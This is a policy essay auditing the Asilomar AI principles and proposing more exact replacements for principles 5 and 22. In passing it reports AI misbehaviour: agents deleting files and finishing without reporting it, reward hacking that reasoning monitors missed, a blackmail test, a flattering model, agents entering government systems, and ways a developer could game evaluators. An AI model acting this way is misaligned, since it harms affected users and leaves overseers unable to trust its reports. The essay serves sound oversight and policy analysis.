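Oversight at scale has become harder than the robot example suggests, because agents do so much work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for its security incidents and missed one. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them because no human team could have. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad, but it depended on one Claude model to detect misconduct by others.

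Other ways of checking have weaknesses too. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. He therefore plants loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes but doesn't directly measure the use of any he didn't think of. The UK institute found that reading a model's written reasoning missed some of the cheating, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

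The side effects that early AI safety work illustrated with broken vases now more often involve files. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent has to free space in a shared store, and Faisal describes a run in which it deleted a large file that another team was using and then finished without reporting it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% involve an agent doing more than the user wanted, 17% a destructive action, and only 6% reward hacking. About 3% describe severe harm. Nobody verified the complaints, and users probably notice a missing file more readily than a rigged test, so the proportions may reflect what users can see more than what agents do.

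Safe exploration mattered less at first because language models learn mostly from existing text. A model can learn that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous without trying it. The problem is returning as developers train agents by trial and error, and they now address it by keeping the agents in an environment where their mistakes can't hurt anyone.

The problem of distributional shift, where a system meets situations that differ from those it was trained on, has changed the most. The 2016 paper focused mainly on systems that make confident mistakes on unfamiliar input. In the blackmail test, Claude 4 understood the emails well enough, but its good behaviour didn't carry over because almost all of its safety training had been chat.

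The paper was a better forecast than principle 10. It used robots and video games as examples, but it described each failure precisely enough for researchers to recognise it ten years later in a kind of system that hardly existed at the time. It covered little about deliberate misuse of AI, or about models that notice when someone is testing them.

### Whose values?

Principle 10 refers to "human values" as though there were only one set. Stefano Ermon of Stanford told Conn that defining them was the real challenge, because people from different cultures and backgrounds would define them very differently. In practice, training a language model settles which values it reflects, whether or not anyone has discussed the choice.

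At first, a few dozen people decided which values language models would be trained to follow. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of the comparisons, the "human" preference depended on which contractor made the choice. OpenAI also wrote the contractors' instructions, and its researchers acknowledged that the result reflected this particular group.

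The effect shows up in political and moral opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people. They represented some groups badly, including older people and widows.

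A written constitution at least lets outsiders see which values a company chose, and it can also let them help choose. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the result. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. The experiment covered only one country, and Anthropic still chose the values for its main models itself.

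Francesca Rossi gave a different answer to the question of whose values should count. She told the Future of Life Institute that a person working closely with a machine should be really sure that it "works with values aligned to that person". This suits a personal assistant and is close to what users expect, but one person's values can conflict with other people's. If a landlord asks for an advertisement that will quietly put off families with children, a system aligned to the landlord's values will write it, even though this conflicts with the families' values. Developers deal with such cases by ranking the interests involved, usually putting their own rules first, then the business that uses the model, then the user. The families' interests count in this ranking only if the developer's rules protect them.

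Events supported Rossi's objection that principle 10 should not apply only to autonomous systems. For about two years after ChatGPT appeared, most people used language models only to produce text, and under the Asilomar wording a developer could have said that the principle did not yet apply. The flattering version of GPT-4o had little or no autonomy, but it could still do harm by telling people that their bad ideas were brilliant.

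However, deleting "highly autonomous" would not have been enough. Anthropic aligned its chat models reasonably well, and Kutasov and colleagues found that this was sufficient while people mainly chatted with them. It was no longer sufficient once the same models had tools and a task to finish on their own. A developer who follows Rossi's advice and starts with the simplest chatbot still has to retest the system each time it gains a new kind of autonomy.

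## How to draft a principle that lasts

Principle 10 left out chatbots because of the words "highly autonomous", and other clauses in the audit failed because of short phrases such as "designed to" and "comes close". Seven drafting steps follow from these cases. Each has a drawback, so a drafter will sometimes be right to skip one.

1. **Describe the effect you want to prevent, not the machine you imagine.** "Designed to" let general-purpose models slip past principle 22. Engineers can fairly object that they know what they are building but not what effects it will have. It helps to choose an effect that shows up in a test.
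2. **Name who must act.** Only two of the 23 Asilomar principles have a particular group of people as their grammatical subject: "teams" in principle 5 and "designers and builders" in principle 9. In principle 22 it is "AI systems", which can hardly be responsible for their own control. But the group you name may refuse to sign, and everyone you don't name is free to carry on.
3. **Give a trigger that outsiders can observe.** Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Their examples are the computing power used in training and the number of users. Both are fairly easy to check, but neither measures danger directly. A flat ban on an act needs no trigger.
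4. **Name a judge.** Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, complains that the White House Accord leaves audits to company boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A government judge has drawbacks too. Developers saw the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a contract term, and may not want officials deciding on their launches.
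5. **State the cost, and what happens if rivals refuse.** Managers can plan for a safeguard if they know they can't launch without it. Anthropic wanted its scaling policy to work in this way, as an "internal forcing function". The danger of a clause about rivals is that a company can nearly always find a careless one, so the clause should limit how far the promise can loosen.
6. **Set a date for revision.** Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the measure behind a threshold as well as update the number. A scheduled review also gives a company a respectable occasion to weaken its promise. The old wording should therefore apply until the company has published the new one, with a reason for each change.
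7. **Separate what you promise from what you ask of everyone.** A company can then keep its own half whatever its rivals do. It can also move everything expensive into the other half, so readers should check where the costly measures ended up.

### Eleven clauses compared

The table shows which steps each clause follows and how it did on the five tests. The marks were assigned for this audit, and no second rater has checked them. Eleven clauses are also far too few for statistics.

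| Clause | Steps followed | Foresight | Fit | Uptake | Compliance | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar 5, races | Effect, actor | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Untested |
| Asilomar 10, value alignment | Effect (partly) | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Untested |
| Asilomar 15, shared prosperity | Effect | Unclear | Too vague | Unclear | Too vague | Untested |
| Asilomar 18, weapons race | Effect | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Untested |
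| Asilomar 22, self-improvement | Effect (partly) | Good | Poor | Unclear | Fair | Untested |
| OECD principles, 2019 | Actor, revision | Good | Good | Good | Not measured | Untested |
| OpenAI, stop-and-assist, 2018 | Actor, trigger (partly), own promise | Good | Poor | Poor | Untested | Fair |
| Google, weapons ban, 2018 | Effect, actor, own promise | Good | Fair | Unclear | Unclear | Poor |
| OpenAI, cap on returns, 2019 | Actor, trigger, own promise | Untested | Good | Poor | Untested | Poor |
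| Anthropic, promise to pause, 2023 | Effect, actor, trigger, judge (internal), rivals, own promise | Good | Fair | Good | Untested | Poor |
| Anthropic, two military limits, 2025 | Effect, actor, own promise | Too recent | Good | Unclear | Unclear | Good |

Vague clauses did about as well on foresight as exact ones, probably because people mostly remember the texts that were right about something. Drafting matters more for fit and compliance, where a clause that doesn't say who is responsible or include anything measurable tends to be judged too vague.

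The retention column is the hardest to interpret. Companies dropped three of the five promises they had made about themselves, and nobody dropped an Asilomar principle, but the Future of Life Institute has had to give up nothing to keep its list. The exact clauses in the table are also the ones whose authors had something to lose, and a sample this small can't separate the effect of exact wording from the effect of having something to lose. It also can't show whether an independent judge helps, because none of the eleven clauses has one.

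### Breadth against force

A broadly worded principle survives and spreads, but it binds nobody. Exact wording does bind the people who wrote it, which gives them a reason to drop it. California's legislature has dealt with both kinds of principle.

The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), which supports the Asilomar principles as "guiding values", passed the state senate 39–0 in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic, but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Five years later the state assembly passed a nearly identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), 74–0. The committee's analysis lists no organisation for or against it. The resolution required nothing of AI companies, so they had no reason to lobby against it, and apparently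 nobody else thought it worth supporting.

The California Legislature's *AJR 6* (2023) quoted principle 20, on how profoundly advanced AI could change life on Earth, to support a specific request that the federal government halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The resolution never got past the committee that would approve ACR 96 by 10 votes to 0 that July. The comparison is suggestive, but it is only one pair, and ACR 96 itself later lapsed in the senate.

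A clause that is later dropped may still do more good than one that lasts. As an invented example, suppose a company makes 20 safety decisions a year. An exact clause that changes one decision in ten and lasts seven years changes 14 decisions. A broad clause that changes one in 500 would need 350 years to change as many there, but only seven years if 50 similar companies adopted it. A broad clause is therefore worth having if a great many companies adopt it and it changes at least a few decisions. For most of the Asilomar principles, nobody has shown that they change even a few.

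One compromise is to start with a broad text that many can sign and add exact promises later. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration by governments and companies, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by technical standards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the text too weak. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, and it promises outside testing only "where appropriate". If the exact promises never follow, the signatories will have received credit for committing to very little.

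A deadline is the easiest way to guard against that. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of the leading developers, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Anyone will be able to check on 1 January 2027 whether they did. But the deadline puts no pressure on any particular government, because the demand is addressed to all of them.

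### What the 90% rule selected for

Under the 90% rule at Asilomar, any 11 people in a room of 100 could block a clause. If 15 of the 100 worked for companies that a clause would bind, they could block it on their own. The rule therefore favoured clauses that required little of anyone in the room.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object more to who took part. The conference was by invitation, and people with a financial interest in AI helped to run it. Well-known critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, were absent. Blue and Hogan call the resulting principles a "harmful diversion" that directed attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

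Some of the criticism of individual clauses is convincing. Principle 12 gives people control over the data they "generate", and Blue and Hogan point out that it omits the data that others collect about them. Someone who had studied surveillance would probably have noticed the omission. Other criticisms go too far. Blue and Hogan write that the sessions dealt partly with ways to circumvent regulation, but the legal session they quote was about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. And 13 of the 23 principles come under ethics and values, including ones on privacy and the use of AI in courts.

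The defence is that agreement was the aim, and that a sentence rivals and academics have all accepted can be useful later. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, quoted principle 20 to an industry whose leaders had endorsed it. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The earlier agreement gave the institute a good argument but no power to stop the companies, which carried on training.

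Inviting more kinds of people would have made the process fairer, but under the same 90% rule it would probably have made the wording vaguer, since more groups could have blocked a clause. Organisers who want both broad participation and exact wording could publish every version of a clause with its level of support and the names of its backers. A legislator might have found a clause with 60% support more useful than one with 95% if only the first specified who must act and who would judge whether they had complied.

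The Future of Life Institute has since joined a broader coalition. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include trade unions, religious organisations and parents' groups.

### From statement to law

The 2017 Asilomar conference on AI took its setting and much of its prestige from an earlier one. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met there to discuss the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some experiments, and the meeting recommended ways to contain the new organisms. Blue and Hogan recount that in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. That took a year, and it helped that one agency was paying for much of the work. AI developers raise most of their money privately, so no funder could do the same for the 2017 list.

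California shows how little an endorsement can lead to. On 23 August 2023, the day a senate committee received ACR 96, another resolution, the California Legislature's *SCR 17* (2023), took effect. It committed lawmakers to "examining and implementing" the principles of the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That is stronger than "support", but still far from a rule that a company could break.

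The company safety frameworks have had more influence on law than the Asilomar principles. Anthropic says the principles behind the frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. This is the company's own account, but all three closely resemble the frameworks in requiring or asking developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Companies had been doing this for about two years, which gave legislators a working example to copy. The Asilomar principles don't describe any document or procedure, so they offered legislators nothing comparable.

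Under SB 53, a company can also be fined for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them modest. Anthropic now meets the legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A law that set minimum content for such frameworks would reduce the temptation to promise less.

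The OECD instead revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. This is one of the few cases in which you can trace a phrase from a voluntary statement into binding law, though the phrase defines a term rather than imposing a duty.

### The heads of state in 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a statement on frontier AI that can be compared almost line by line with the Asilomar list. Reports differ on how many countries signed. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 people, but two are from Finland and one is the Commission's president. That makes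 20 countries, which matches the official count in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement remained open to new signatories, so a later count could be higher.

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | The call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions (16) | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
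| Safety | Systems should be safe, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" (6) | Companies should have mandatory tests before release, and independent evaluators with enough access |
| Cooperation | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners (5) | Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents |
| Shared benefit | AI should benefit as many people as possible (14) | Oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits |
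| Self-improvement | Strict controls (22) | Not mentioned, but states would meet when AI crosses "capability thresholds" |
| Human values | Goals and behaviour should align with them (10) | Not mentioned; AI must comply with international law |

Most of the aims survived. The largest change is that each demand is now addressed to specific parties, such as companies, governments or the members of the UN. Leaders also asked for control and compliance with the law instead of the human values in the 2017 list. Those requirements are narrower, but a court or an inspector would find them much easier to judge.

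The call still has no numerical thresholds, date or penalty. It asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution to set standards and check compliance. The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, had not signed when Stanciuc reported on it, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India. Aguirre's institute had included no sanctions in the list it published in 2017, but three days after the launch of the call, he asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements.

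### Principle 5, rewritten

In place of the single sentence about cooperation and corner-cutting, a company could promise this:

> Before we test a new model, we will publish a list of safety tests, and we will complete every test on it before release. The list will include every test we ran on our previous model, unless our outside evaluator agrees that a replacement finds the same faults. The evaluator will publish its findings on the day of release. If one of our models enters a system without permission, we will tell other developers and the government within three days of finding out. We will search our records for such cases every month. We expect to lose some launches to competitors. If a rival releases a comparable model first, the evaluator may let us finish the slowest tests while no more than 10,000 people use ours. Tests for hacking and weapons must always come first. We ask every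 company that trains or sells comparable models to promise the same, and governments to confirm that sharing test methods and incident reports is lawful. This text applies until we publish a revised text or our reasons for keeping this one, which we will do by 31 January each year.

The limit on users is a number because a percentage would let too many people in: 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million.

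It is easy to write a clause that covers events you already know about, so the last column is the more useful test.

| Event | Would it have applied? | How the company could have evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft announce chatbots, February 2023 | Yes, to both before release, although Microsoft's ran on an OpenAI model | Publish a very short list, since a first list has nothing to match |
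| OpenAI reportedly squeezes GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a week, May 2024 | Yes, if it had left out or weakened a test it ran on GPT-4 | Run every test badly |
| Testers reportedly get days instead of months, April 2025 | Only if the faster tests found fewer faults | Persuade the evaluator that automation had made up the difference |
| OpenAI's agents enter other organisations' systems, mid-2026 | Yes, to the incident report, but not to the testing itself | Fail to notice |

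The last case is the most worrying. Görgen writes that OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator. A three-day deadline that starts when a company finds out about an incident gives it a reason not to look very hard. The monthly search is meant to counter this, though Anthropic's first search for its own incidents missed one.

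The rewrite would also allow a company to complete every test, fail several and release the model anyway. Like the original, it deals with rushing, so the company would need a separate trigger for dangerous results. But the evaluator's findings would be public on the same day.

The short first list is harder to fix. Developers could agree on a common one. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want the industry to lead on standards, with government oversight. Industry-led standards would give the term "safety standards" the meaning it lacked in 2017, but companies could also agree on a list that suited all of them, so someone else should be able to add tests.

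### Principle 22, rewritten

Here the trigger is the share of research that AI leads, because it can rise before the pace of progress visibly changes.

> Every month we will publish the share of our AI research tasks that AI leads, based on a sample our outside evaluator draws and rates. Once the share passes 10%, if a new model beats our best earlier one on the evaluator's tests, neither it nor any early version of it will work on research, code or data for later models until 60 days after its training ends. Once the share passes 50%, the model must also wait until the evaluator reports that our staff can explain how it differs from the last. If we fail to publish a month's figure, we will act as though the share had passed 50%. We expect to lose at least 60 days of each new model's help. If a rival with a comparable model does not wait, the evaluator may shorten our 60 days to 14. We ask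 governments to make the same wait binding on every developer. We will revise or confirm these numbers every six months.

The rule would probably have required only a monthly figure from Google for AlphaEvolve in May 2025. That seems right, since people still did nearly all the research. In February 2026, OpenAI said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug their own training. Whether OpenAI could have continued under the rule would have depended on a share it hasn't published. It could have continued if that share was as low as Anthropic's at the time, but it would have had to stop if it didn't publish a figure, which gives companies a strong reason to measure.

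If Anthropic's share grew at a constant monthly rate from 1% in February to 26% in August, it multiplied by 26^(1/6), or about 1.72, each month. That gives 8.8% in June and 15% in July, so the wait would have begun in August. Quarterly averages might have sounded reasonable to a drafter, but they would have been much too slow. The April to June average is under 6% on these assumptions, and the next figure wouldn't have come out until October.

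The easiest way to evade the rule is to put a person nominally in charge of a task that AI does. The evaluator therefore has to rate the tasks and see the records that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment. A developer could also train a model to score slightly below its predecessor on the evaluator's tests while doing better at research. Its staff could also keep using the previous model, as with Amodei's waiting period.

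This version is much weaker than the halt the Future of Life Institute now wants, but one developer already waits 14 days, so a longer wait is at least conceivable.

The sentence about rivals is the weakest. An evaluator inside one company can't see whether a competitor is waiting, especially one in another country. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. Until something like that exists, a company that wants the shorter wait will have to rely on rumours about its rivals, and the evaluator should probably refuse the request.
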